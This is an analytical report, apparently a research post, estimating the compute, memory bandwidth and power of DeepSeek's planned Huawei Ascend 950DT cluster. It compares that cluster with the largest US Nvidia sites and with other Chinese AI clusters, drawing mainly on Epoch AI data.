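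Export rules have caused much of the shortage. The United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024 and also restricts the equipment CXMT could use to catch up. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers have raised prices by 20 to 50% as memory has become more expensive.

There has been less news of actual 950DT shipments. In June, a Huawei executive said the company would deploy the chip on its own cloud in August, ahead of the original fourth-quarter date. Also in June, TrendForce reported that DeepSeek was expected to be among the first users. In September, Huawei announced that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), but the announcement could refer to the 950PR.

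The clearest sign of deliveries is a cluster that began operating in southern China in November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes it as the first built on the 950DT. It serves foreign customers and cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 chips at the 250,000 yuan per chip quoted by 虎嗅网, or 2.5% of DeepSeek's order. So Huawei is shipping the chip, but nothing public yet shows it shipping tens of thousands to one site.

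### Who else wants the chips

Huawei's own cloud division is one of DeepSeek's competitors for the supply. It planned to start selling access to Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). DeepSeek can't install the 950DTs that go into that service, though it could rent some of them.

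Liu reported in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before V4's release. Those orders were probably for the 950PR, the only version in mass production at the time. They would compete with DeepSeek's order for compute dies but not for HBM, the scarcest component, which the 950PR doesn't use.

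DeepSeek's own training plans may also compete for Huawei's supply of chips. In November, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reported that the company plans to use Ascend 950 chips as the core hardware for training its next model. Bloomberg's September report that the chips were for inference alone could also be right if the plans have changed since or if the training chips are a separate order. A separate order would probably draw on the same supply, because the 950DT is the version Huawei designed for training.

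Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will also need HBM from early 2027. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), it will have 288 GB, as much as three 96 GB 950DTs. TechNode's figures for a 4,096-chip system work out to about 1.95 PFLOPS in FP8 per chip, a little over twice the speed of a cabinet-grade 950DT. For each gigabyte of memory, the 950DT provides about 40% more compute and 25% more bandwidth than the 960DT. Huawei therefore has a good reason to keep making the 950DT as long as memory is the bottleneck.

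### Three delivery schedules

Production should grow in 2027, but it is hard to say by how much. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to reach 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of the year, and Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share to 70%. If CXMT's output rises steadily and its yield stays the same, Huawei would get about four times as much Chinese-made memory as in 2026, enough for about 970,000 950DTs with 96 GB. If half of that memory went to the 960DT, the rest would be enough for about 480,000 950DTs.

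The schedules below use production rates of 320,000 and 480,000 chips a year. The lower rate covers the case where growth in memory supply is late or goes mostly to the new chip. Both rates assume that deliveries start in January 2027 and continue steadily until they reach 160,000 chips. Compute is the number of chips delivered multiplied by 0.92 PFLOPS, the cabinet's per-chip figure.

| 950DTs made per year | DeepSeek's share | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
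|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | One fifth | 64,000 chips (30,000 H100e) | 96,000 chips (45,000 H100e) |
| 320,000 | One third | 107,000 chips (50,000 H100e) | 160,000 chips (74,000 H100e) |
| 320,000 | One half | 160,000 chips (74,000 H100e) | 160,000 chips (74,000 H100e) |
| 480,000 | One fifth | 96,000 chips (45,000 H100e) | 144,000 chips (67,000 H100e) |
| 480,000 | One third | 160,000 chips (74,000 H100e) | 160,000 chips (74,000 H100e) |

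In two of the five cases, Huawei fills the order within a year, which is faster than Bloomberg's sources expect. The range at the start of this section comes from the other three cases. In the slowest case, the last chips would arrive in mid-2029.

The date deliveries start matters about as much as DeepSeek's share. If DeepSeek receives a third of 320,000 chips a year, starting a quarter earlier or later changes its total at the end of 2027 by 27,000 chips. A delay is plausible if CXMT struggles with its new memory, but DeepSeek could also have begun receiving chips already without anyone reporting it.

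Higher yields would help more than anything else. If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to 50%, it could supply twice as many chips from the same wafers. It has already sent customers a revised version of its HBM3E meant to improve yield.

The Next Web and others reported that the Ulanqab site may open only partially in late 2027 or early 2028, so the end-of-2027 figures count chips delivered, and fewer might be running there. If DeepSeek wants to train its next model on these chips during 2027, it would have to put some of the early deliveries elsewhere, and could use rented data centers.

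## Comparison with the largest Nvidia-based clusters in the United States

The four largest Nvidia-based data centers in the United States each have roughly 10 to 20 times the peak compute of DeepSeek's planned 160,000-chip cluster. They each have about 4 to 7 times its memory bandwidth and 2 to 4 times its IT power. Those sites are already running, while DeepSeek may not have all its chips until 2028 or later. By then the largest American site could have about 50 times the cluster's compute.

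### The four sites

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates as of late November 2026. DeepSeek's row assumes cabinet-grade chips and includes the 14% allowance for networking and storage, because Epoch AI's power figures include that equipment too.

| Site | Date of estimate | Chip type | Chips | H100e | IT power | Compute, DeepSeek = 1 | Power, DeepSeek = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Late November 2026 | Nvidia GB200, GB300 | 580,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 20 | 4.4 |
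| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1 November 2026 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 14 | 2.9 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 30 November 2026 | Nvidia B300 | 305,000 | 770,000 | 676 MW | 10 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | June 2026 | Nvidia GB200 | 304,000 | 769,000 | 636 MW | 10 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab (planned) | 2027 or later | Huawei Ascend 950DT | 160,000 | 74,000 | 285 MW | 1 | 1 |

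The American chip counts are each site's H100e divided by 2.53, the rating of one of these Nvidia chips. The result for Abilene agrees with Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which gives about 50,000 chips for the first of eight similar buildings.

There is good evidence that three of the sites use Nvidia chips. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose parent company, SpaceX, named the GB200 and GB300 in the filing for its share sale, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. OpenAI said that Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to Abilene in June 2025. For Atlanta, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* cites a disclosure of GB200s. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft would install hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs there, along with "other AI accelerators", so a small part of the site may use non-Nvidia chips. For Prometheus, Epoch AI inferred that the chips are B300s.

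The second-largest American site by power, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037 MW), uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips rather than Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

Some of the capacity in the table may not be running. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI estimated from the pace of construction that the last two would be ready by 1 November. Epoch AI last observed capacity at Prometheus on 31 August, when it was 471 MW and 536,000 H100e. The higher figure in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* assumes that two gas power plants opened on schedule. Without them, Prometheus would have about seven times DeepSeek's compute, not ten.

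Several companies can also share one site's compute. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, whereas DeepSeek would presumably have its cluster to itself. But American developers also use several large sites at once, so comparing single sites doesn't show which company has the most compute.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's size

Few companies publish the number of chips at a site, so Epoch AI usually works from the outside in:

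1. **Construction:** Satellite images show when workers clear land, finish roofs and install equipment.
2. **Cooling:** Researchers identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans. A model fitted to hundreds of products converts these into cooling capacity, and from that into IT power.
3. **Permits and statements:** Air-quality permits list backup generators and gas turbines, and companies sometimes disclose a site's power. Both serve as checks on the cooling estimate.
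4. **Chips:** If the owner hasn't named the chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying about a quarter earlier. Dividing IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying by each chip's 8-bit peak gives the compute.

When a company discloses its chips, the calculation can start from them instead. SpaceX listed three blocks of processors at Colossus 2: 110,000 GB200s with about 210 MW, 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. Epoch AI treats these figures as server power. They total 830 MW, and multiplying by the 1.14 allowance for other equipment gives 946 MW, Epoch AI's estimate for the site from June. Separate calculations based on the cooling equipment and gas turbines gave about 850 and 900 MW.

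The disclosure covers 440,000 chips, fewer than the 580,000 in the table. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November, before the estimate rose by 300 MW. Cleanview, which also uses satellite images, estimates roughly 550,000 chips. That is close to Epoch AI's implied count, but xAI advertised the same number in January, so the estimate may not be independent. With only the 440,000 disclosed chips, Colossus 2 would have 15 times DeepSeek's compute.

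The cooling model is fairly accurate where Epoch AI could test it. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI used the model to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly what the permit's water flow implied. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But misidentifying the equipment can ruin an estimate. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for the building.

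Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For compute, it uses a factor of 1.3 for sites that set a record and 1.5 for others. Applying the factor of 1.3 to Colossus 2 gives a range of 15 to 26 times the compute of DeepSeek's planned cluster. If Epoch AI had overestimated Prometheus by a factor of 1.5, that site would still have about seven times the compute of DeepSeek's cluster.

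Some errors have been larger. In June, Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the record holder, with 760,000 H100e at the end of May. By October, it had cut that figure to 419,000 because several of the tents that Meta uses as data halls had not been operating. Infrared drone video later helped establish which tents were operating. On 31 August, the roof vents of four of the six tents in one group were hot, and about two thirds of the neighbouring power plant's capacity was running.

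Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so it has probably not missed a site in the United States much larger than those in the database.

### What the cluster would be in Nvidia chips

DeepSeek's planned 160,000-chip cluster would have a peak FP8 compute of 147,000 PFLOPS, equal to about 29,400 Nvidia GB300s, which would fill about 408 racks of 72. Epoch AI counts 110,000 GB300s as 278,000 H100e, or 2.53 each. At 1,979 TFLOPS per H100e, that gives a GB300 a dense FP8 peak of 5.0 PFLOPS. The GB200 has the same rating.

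The number depends on what the chips are doing:

| Measure | DeepSeek's cluster | Per Nvidia chip | Nvidia chips needed | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 peak | 285 EFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 21,000 | 293 |
| FP8 peak | 147 EFLOPS | 5.0 PFLOPS | 29,400 | 408 |
| Memory bandwidth | 640 PB/s | 8 TB/s | 80,000 | 1,111 |

The FP4 row uses Epoch AI's figure for the B300, the processor in the GB300. The FP8 result ranges from 26,000 chips (357 racks) with the lowest set of Huawei specifications to 32,000 chips (444 racks) with the highest.

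One GB300 has about as much FP8 compute as five and a half 950DTs, so comparing chip counts makes DeepSeek's 160,000-chip cluster look much larger relative to American clusters than it is. The first part of Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI switched on around October 2025, had 110,000 GB200s. DeepSeek's planned cluster would have 45% more chips but only 27% of the compute.

Even Nvidia chip counts can be ambiguous. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" with two B200 GPUs, so a count of 110,000 could mean 220,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that the industry usually counts single GPUs. SpaceX's power figures support that reading, since 210 MW for 110,000 processors is 1.9 kW each. A GPU in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks uses about 2 kW, including its share of the rack's other equipment, and a superchip would need twice as much.

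How DeepSeek's whole cluster compares with a single building at Abilene depends heavily on the measure. The building has about 50,000 Nvidia chips, which provide 127,000 H100e of compute, and 103 MW of IT power. DeepSeek's cluster would have 0.6 times the building's compute, 1.6 times its memory bandwidth and 2.8 times its power.

### The gap in memory bandwidth

Each of the Nvidia chips at these sites has about 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, twice as much as a 950DT. Multiplying by the chip counts above gives these totals:

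| Site | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth, DeepSeek = 1 | Compute, DeepSeek = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 4,700 PB/s | 7.3 | 20 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 3,200 PB/s | 5.0 | 14 |
| Meta Prometheus | 2,400 PB/s | 3.8 | 10 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 2,400 PB/s | 3.8 | 10 |

The practical gap for inference lies between the two columns, because decode depends more on bandwidth and prefill depends more on compute. Software or network problems on Huawei's side could widen the gap.

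The bandwidth totals are less certain than the compute totals because they depend on chip counts that Epoch AI mostly inferred, while its compute estimates already allow for some uncertainty about which chips a site has. The main result would hold even if the chip counts were far off. An Nvidia chip has over five times the 950DT's FP8 speed but only twice its bandwidth, so comparing bandwidth instead of compute shrinks any of these gaps by a factor of 2.7.

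### A record size in 2024

At 65,000 to 81,000 H100e, DeepSeek's planned cluster would have been close to the largest in the world in August 2024. Epoch AI gives the record that month as 80,000 H100e, at a Google site in Nebraska. Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis, took the record on 2 September with 100,000 H100e.

If Huawei delivered all the chips by the end of 2027, DeepSeek would reach that size about three years and four months after Google. If deliveries took until mid-2028, the lag would be nearly four years.

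Colossus 1, as it stood in February 2025, is the closest match in power and memory bandwidth. It had 200,000 H100e and, according to Epoch AI, 278 MW of IT power, compared with 285 MW for DeepSeek's cluster. It probably consisted of 200,000 H100s and H200s. If all of them had been H100s, at 3.35 TB/s each, their total memory bandwidth would have been 670 PB/s, slightly more than the 640 PB/s of DeepSeek's cluster. The H200s have faster memory, so the true figure was somewhat higher.

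Colossus 1 has since grown to 276,000 H100e and 340 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and Anthropic rents all of it. It is the most useful American site for comparing how much compute each cluster gets from a similar amount of electricity. It has 3.7 times the compute of DeepSeek's cluster with 1.2 times the IT power, even though many of its chips are from Nvidia's older generation.

### American sites in early 2028: a projection

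Comparing DeepSeek's future cluster with today's American sites understates the gap. Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Colossus 2's 1.475 million H100e would grow to 5.3 million by 1 January 2028 (13 months, or 1.86 doublings). Epoch AI's trend line gives 5.2 million, with a 90% prediction interval of 3.6 to 7.6 million. A site of that size would have 70 times the compute of DeepSeek's full cluster.

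The trend is only an extrapolation from ten records, one of them the Prometheus figure that Epoch AI later cut. Sites already under construction are a firmer basis. The table lists the compute that Epoch AI expects at the start of 2028 at sites whose owners mainly use Nvidia chips:

| Site | Projected H100e, 1 January 2028 | DeepSeek's full cluster = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 3.7 million | 50 |
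| Colossus 2 | 1.8 million | 25 |
| Microsoft's site beside Abilene | 1.5 million | 20 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | 14 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million | 13 |

The Hyperion and Microsoft figures date from June 2026 and the others from August or later. This comparison excludes two other very large sites, one because its owner, Google, uses its own chips, and the other because Epoch AI does not name its user.

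If DeepSeek had only 30,000 to 50,000 H100e by then, as in the slower delivery schedules, Hyperion would have about 75 to 125 times as much compute. As long as the record keeps doubling every seven months, each seven-month delay in Huawei's deliveries halves the cluster's size relative to the record.

Power is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power has doubled about every ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. At that rate, it would grow from 1,246 MW in late November 2026 to about 3,100 MW at the start of 2028, 11 times DeepSeek's 285 MW. But Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have only 1,676 MW, about half as much. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to be the largest in the country, would have 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028.

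Compute can keep growing faster than power because newer chips deliver more compute per megawatt. Hyperion's projected figures work out to about 2,200 H100e per megawatt, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2 has now. If Meta filled Hyperion with today's chips, it would have roughly 2 million H100e, or 27 times DeepSeek's total.

Any of these projections could be too high or too low. In August, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to stay at 946 MW until February 2027, but the site grew sooner. Prometheus has grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected in June. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. OpenAI is also building in Shackelford County, Texas, where its site could reach 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2028.

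Announced capacity needs a larger discount than capacity already under construction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of all proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. The discount for Hyperion should be smaller, since Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely. Even a quarter of Hyperion's projected compute would be about 12 times that of DeepSeek's full cluster. Uptime Institute's caution applies at least as much to a gigawatt campus in Ulanqab.

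Elon Musk's forecasts for Colossus 2 are worth taking seriously as plans, but his dates are not reliable enough to use as data. In January 2026, he presented it as a gigawatt site. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling there. By mid-June, about five months after Musk's claim, the site had passed a gigawatt of facility power and its IT power had reached 946 MW.

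### If DeepSeek filled the whole gigawatt

DeepSeek's reported order would use only part of its planned site. A full gigawatt could power 468,000 to 640,000 950DTs, or 217,000 to 297,000 H100e at 0.464 H100e per chip. Colossus 1 today has more than the midpoint of that range, with a third of the power.

| Site | Compute, full DeepSeek gigawatt = 1 | Bandwidth, full DeepSeek gigawatt = 1 |
|---|---|---|
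| Colossus 2 | 5.0–6.8 | 1.8–2.5 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 3.4–4.7 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Meta Prometheus | 2.6–3.5 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 2.6–3.5 | 1.0–1.3 |

The full site would have nearly the same memory bandwidth as Prometheus or Fairwater Atlanta has now. Its compute would match that of the largest American site in the first half of 2025, which grew from 200,000 to 300,000 H100e during that period.

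The gigawatt figure for Ulanqab also may not be comparable with the figures in Epoch AI's tables. Epoch AI notes that companies announcing gigawatt campuses sometimes mean facility power, which includes cooling and electrical losses, while Colossus 2's 1,246 MW is IT power alone. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and losses, Colossus 2's facility power would be about 1.5 to 1.7 GW. A DeepSeek site with one gigawatt of facility power would therefore be roughly 60 to 67% of the size of Colossus 2, compared with 80% if both figures were IT power.

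Even a full gigawatt of Huawei's 950DTs would have only 6 to 8% of the compute that Epoch AI projects for Hyperion at the start of 2028, though Huawei's later chips could raise that share.

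## Comparison with earlier Chinese AI clusters

DeepSeek's planned cluster would be one of the largest in China, but probably not the largest. Epoch AI estimates that two sites running on Huawei chips already have more than the 74,000 H100e that DeepSeek would get. One is a campus in Ulanqab itself, with 123,000 H100e, and the other is Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000. Horinger's lead is too small to be certain.

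The table uses the same units as the comparison with American sites. Where the owner hasn't named the chip, the range covers plausible candidates.

| Cluster | Status | Chips | H100e | IT power | Compute, DeepSeek's plan = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | Planned | 160,000 Ascend 950DT | 74,000 | 285 MW | 1 |
| DeepSeek's A100 cluster | Running by 2024 | 10,000 Nvidia A100 | 3,200 | unknown | 0.04 |
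| DeepSeek's V3 training cluster | Running in 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | 2,000 | 3 MW | 0.03 |
| One CloudMatrix 384 | Running, over 1,000 installed | 384 Ascend 910C | 295 | 0.56 MW | 0.004 |
| VNET campus, Ulanqab | Running | about 160,000 Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 1.7 |
| Huawei Horinger | Running, not known to be full | at least 105,000 Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 1.1 |
| Sugon, Zhengzhou | Running | 100,000, Chinese-made | 25,000–50,000 | unknown | 0.3–0.7 |
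| Meituan | In use by June 2026 | 50,000, Chinese-made | 7,500–38,000 | unknown | 0.1–0.5 |
| Z.AI | Built, partly switched on | unknown | unknown | up to 1,000 MW | unknown |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Running, half of it by assumption | 213,000 Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | 0.4 |
| Yiwu County, Xinjiang | Planned in 2025, no sign of completion | 80,500 Nvidia H100 and H200 | 80,500 | about 100 MW | 1.1 |
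| Envision, Ulanqab | Open, not known to be full | unknown | unknown | 2,000 MW planned | unknown |

### DeepSeek's own clusters

DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its Fire-Flyer system described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. The A100 has no FP8 mode, so the H100e scale uses the chip's 8-bit integer speed instead. The conversion in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works out to 0.315 H100e per A100, or about 3,200 H100e for the cluster. DeepSeek's planned cluster would have 23 times as much compute.

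The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 count as 2,048 H100e, because the H800 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100. The Ulanqab order would provide 36 times that cluster's compute and 93 times its memory bandwidth.

The increase over DeepSeek's current computing power is likely to be smaller than these ratios, because the company has since trained V4-Pro, which has more than twice as many parameters as V3, and has probably rented machine rooms in Ulanqab. Nobody outside the company knows how much smaller the increase will be.

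### Huawei-based clusters

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses the company's older chips, has a peak of 300 PFLOPS in BF16. Matching DeepSeek's planned cluster would take about 250 of these systems by 8-bit compute, 260 by BF16 compute and 520 by memory bandwidth.

Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers by September 2025, according to CGTN (2025), an average of roughly 15 systems, or 5,800 chips, per customer. Lockwood, citing Huawei, gives a total of more than 1,000 systems a year later. If all are full-size, they contain at least 384,000 chips and have four times the compute of DeepSeek's planned cluster.

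The largest known concentration of 910Cs is probably at the Ulanqab campus of VNET, a Chinese data center company. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e and 221 MW across four finished buildings. At ChinaTalk's 0.77 H100e per 910C, that is about 160,000 chips, the same number DeepSeek plans to use. VNET has said the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips but labels this speculative.

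Epoch AI also inferred the type of chip, and there is some reason to doubt that inference. It dates all four buildings to 1 December 2025 or earlier. 160,000 chips would have filled 417 CloudMatrix systems, but less than three months before that date, Huawei had counted only a little over 300 systems across all its customers. The estimate could still be right, because Huawei also sells the 910C in smaller servers, but this one campus would have needed a very large share of the supply.

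Nvidia's H20 is the obvious alternative, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for H20s elsewhere, 221 MW would support about 279,000 of them, which would provide only 42,000 H100e. VNET's campus would then have less compute than DeepSeek's cluster.

Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 388,000 H100e and 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, shortly before the earliest reported opening of DeepSeek's site. Reaching that much compute with 910Cs alone would take another 345,000 chips, 80% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If VNET's remaining buildings received 950DTs instead, the total would be about 250,000 H100e. Either way, the campus would have three to five times the compute of DeepSeek's cluster.

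The evidence that Horinger uses Huawei chips is much stronger, because Huawei owns the buildings. Epoch AI judged that three of them were operating, based on signs such as vapour above the cooling towers and the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. It can't see how many racks are full, so it multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for data centers in the surrounding district. If every rack were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e.

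Another building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e in late December 2026. The building that Epoch AI expects to hold 950DTs would raise the total to 141,000 in February 2028, about when DeepSeek's site might open.

Most installations are far smaller than these two sites. Shenzhen, for example, has a Huawei cluster with 10,000 910Cs, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Shenzhen Launches 10,000-Card Huawei AI Cluster to Challenge Global Compute Limits*, which cites a local newspaper. That is about 7,700 H100e, a tenth of the compute DeepSeek plans.

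### Clusters with other or unnamed Chinese chips

In July 2026, the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon put into use Dawning 8000, a cluster of 100,000 cards, which are boards that each hold an AI chip (毛 and 梁, *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成*, 2026). The state broadcaster reported that the country's first all-Chinese cluster of that size is in Zhengzhou (央视新闻, *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形*, 2026), and this is almost certainly the same machine.

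Sugon has given no official total for its speed, but two clues lead to nearly the same number:

- **A smaller Sugon cluster:** Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* gives just over 5 EFLOPS for 10,240 cards. At the same speed per card, 100,000 cards would reach about 49 EFLOPS.
- **An engineer's comparison:** an engineer told 央视新闻 that the cluster could do in one second what all of humanity could calculate in 200 years. If 8 billion people each do one calculation a second, that comes to 50 EFLOPS.

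Neither clue includes the number format. If the 50 EFLOPS are 8-bit operations, the cluster has about 25,000 H100e. If they are 16-bit operations and the chip runs twice as fast in 8-bit, it has about 50,000. DeepSeek's cluster would have more compute in either case, though Sugon has started work on a second system of this size.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Outlook Business. The chips would provide about 38,000 H100e if they were 910Cs, but only 7,500 if they were as slow as the Alibaba chips that ChinaTalk estimates at 0.15 H100e each.

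Meituan's cluster has already done the kind of work that DeepSeek's engineers couldn't complete on Ascend chips with R2, and it used 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly used to post-train V4-Pro. It is the best evidence in this comparison that a Chinese company can use tens of thousands of domestic chips together.

Reported deployments of Alibaba's own chips have been smaller. The company opened a 10,000-chip site with China Telecom in Guangdong in April, according to Quartz (2026). At 0.15 H100e per chip, the site would provide about 1,500 H100e, less than DeepSeek used for V3.

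### Two gigawatt sites with unknown contents

Z.AI, another Chinese model developer, has finished a 1 GW data center for Chinese chips and turned on part of it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter. The source didn't name the chip supplier, but Z.AI's earlier training suggests it is Huawei.

The site is very unlikely to be filled with 910Cs. At CloudMatrix's 1.46 kW per chip, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 685,000 of them, roughly 60% more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Bloomberg's source also said that Z.AI had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs would have about 7,700 H100e, so several would fall well short of DeepSeek's plan unless they were much larger than that.

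Envision's Ulanqab campus is even harder to compare. The company told Global Times that the campus has a planned capacity of 2 GW and can support a million GPUs, but didn't say how many chips are installed. A million would be two thirds of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the campus can't plausibly have opened with that many Huawei chips.

The GPU figure also can't be converted to compute without knowing the chip. A million H20s would provide 150,000 H100e, and a million 950DTs about 464,000. Envision claims the highest token output of any single AI data center in the world, but that would depend on the installed chips and the models they run. Until the company or its customers disclose some of these details, the campus is evidence that Ulanqab has room for very large clusters, but not that it already has one larger than DeepSeek's.

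### Nvidia chips at Zhangbei

Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, is the best example of why ranking clusters by H100e can mislead. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates 32,000 H100e and 169 MW and infers that the chips are H20s. The page gives no chip count, but a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia (2026) lists 213,211 chips. An H20's dense FP8 peak is 296 TFLOPS, or 0.15 H100e, so 213,211 of them equal about 32,000 H100e.

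Each H20 has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the same as a 950DT. The calculation for the site is:

213,211 chips × 4 TB/s = 853 PB/s

Zhangbei therefore has less than half the compute of DeepSeek's planned cluster but a third more memory bandwidth.

In a speed test by LMSYS, H20s generated 584 output tokens per second each. At that rate, Zhangbei could generate about 125 million tokens per second with V4-Pro. The earlier estimates for the 950DT imply that DeepSeek's cluster could generate 72 to 195 million at a similar speed for each user. The two sites could therefore be about equally fast at generating answers, although DeepSeek's would process prompts more than twice as fast.

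This result assumes that all six buildings at Zhangbei are running. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from December 2025, shows snow in some of the cooling fans on two of them, which suggests that those fans were off. Epoch AI counted only three buildings as operational at that point and assumed that the other three would follow in early January. With only three, Zhangbei would have 16,000 H100e and 427 PB/s, less than DeepSeek's plan on both measures.

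### The 2025 plans for western China

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the country's western deserts. Tom's Hardware counts 39 data centers in the plans, while Zuhair's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* counts 36. About 80,500 of the chips were for one site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, which would have had slightly more compute than DeepSeek's planned cluster.

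There is no public evidence that the companies ever got the chips. American rules barred sales of both models to China when the plans became public, and Zuhair found no sign that the developers had a source for so many chips. The American sources Bloomberg asked didn't know of the project.

Smuggling could have supplied some of these chips. ChinaTalk's median estimates are that 140,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025. The desert sites would have needed about a quarter of that two-year total, which is possible but a lot for one group of projects.

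Xinjiang does have a smaller, finished data center. Tom's Hardware cites official statements that it has 24,000 PFLOPS of compute, equal to about 12,000 H100s. That works out to 2 PFLOPS per H100, which could be either the chip's peak for dense 8-bit operations or its 16-bit peak with sparsity. If the 12,000 figure is right, the site has about a sixth of the compute of DeepSeek's planned cluster.

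### Whether "one of the largest" is right

Bloomberg's description holds up. Both Outlook Business and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) kept its cautious wording, "among" or "one of" the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. The stronger claim that DeepSeek's would be the largest depends on the measure:

| | DeepSeek (planned) | VNET, Ulanqab | Huawei Horinger | Alibaba Zhangbei |
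|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 160,000 | 160,000 | at least 105,000 | 213,000 |
| H100e | 74,000 | 123,000 | 81,000 | 32,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 640 PB/s | 510 PB/s | about 340 PB/s | 850 PB/s |
| IT power | 285 MW | 221 MW | 170 MW | 169 MW |

Among the Huawei sites, DeepSeek's cluster would rank third in compute but first in memory bandwidth, and it would roughly tie with VNET's in the number of chips. With Zhangbei included, the only measure on which it would rank first is electricity use. (Horinger's bandwidth assumes that all its chips are 910Cs.)

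DeepSeek's cluster could rank above Horinger in compute, because Epoch AI's usual margin of uncertainty for sites like these is a factor of 1.5. That gives a range of 54,000 to 122,000 H100e for Horinger and 82,000 to 185,000 for VNET. DeepSeek's cluster would match VNET only if VNET were at the very bottom of its range and DeepSeek received the fastest grade of the 950DT (84,000 H100e), or if Epoch AI has misidentified VNET's chips.

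These comparisons set a future cluster against sites as they are now. By the time DeepSeek has its chips, VNET and Horinger should be much larger, and Z.AI may have filled more of its gigawatt of capacity. To be the largest in China in 2028, a cluster would probably need several times 74,000 H100e.

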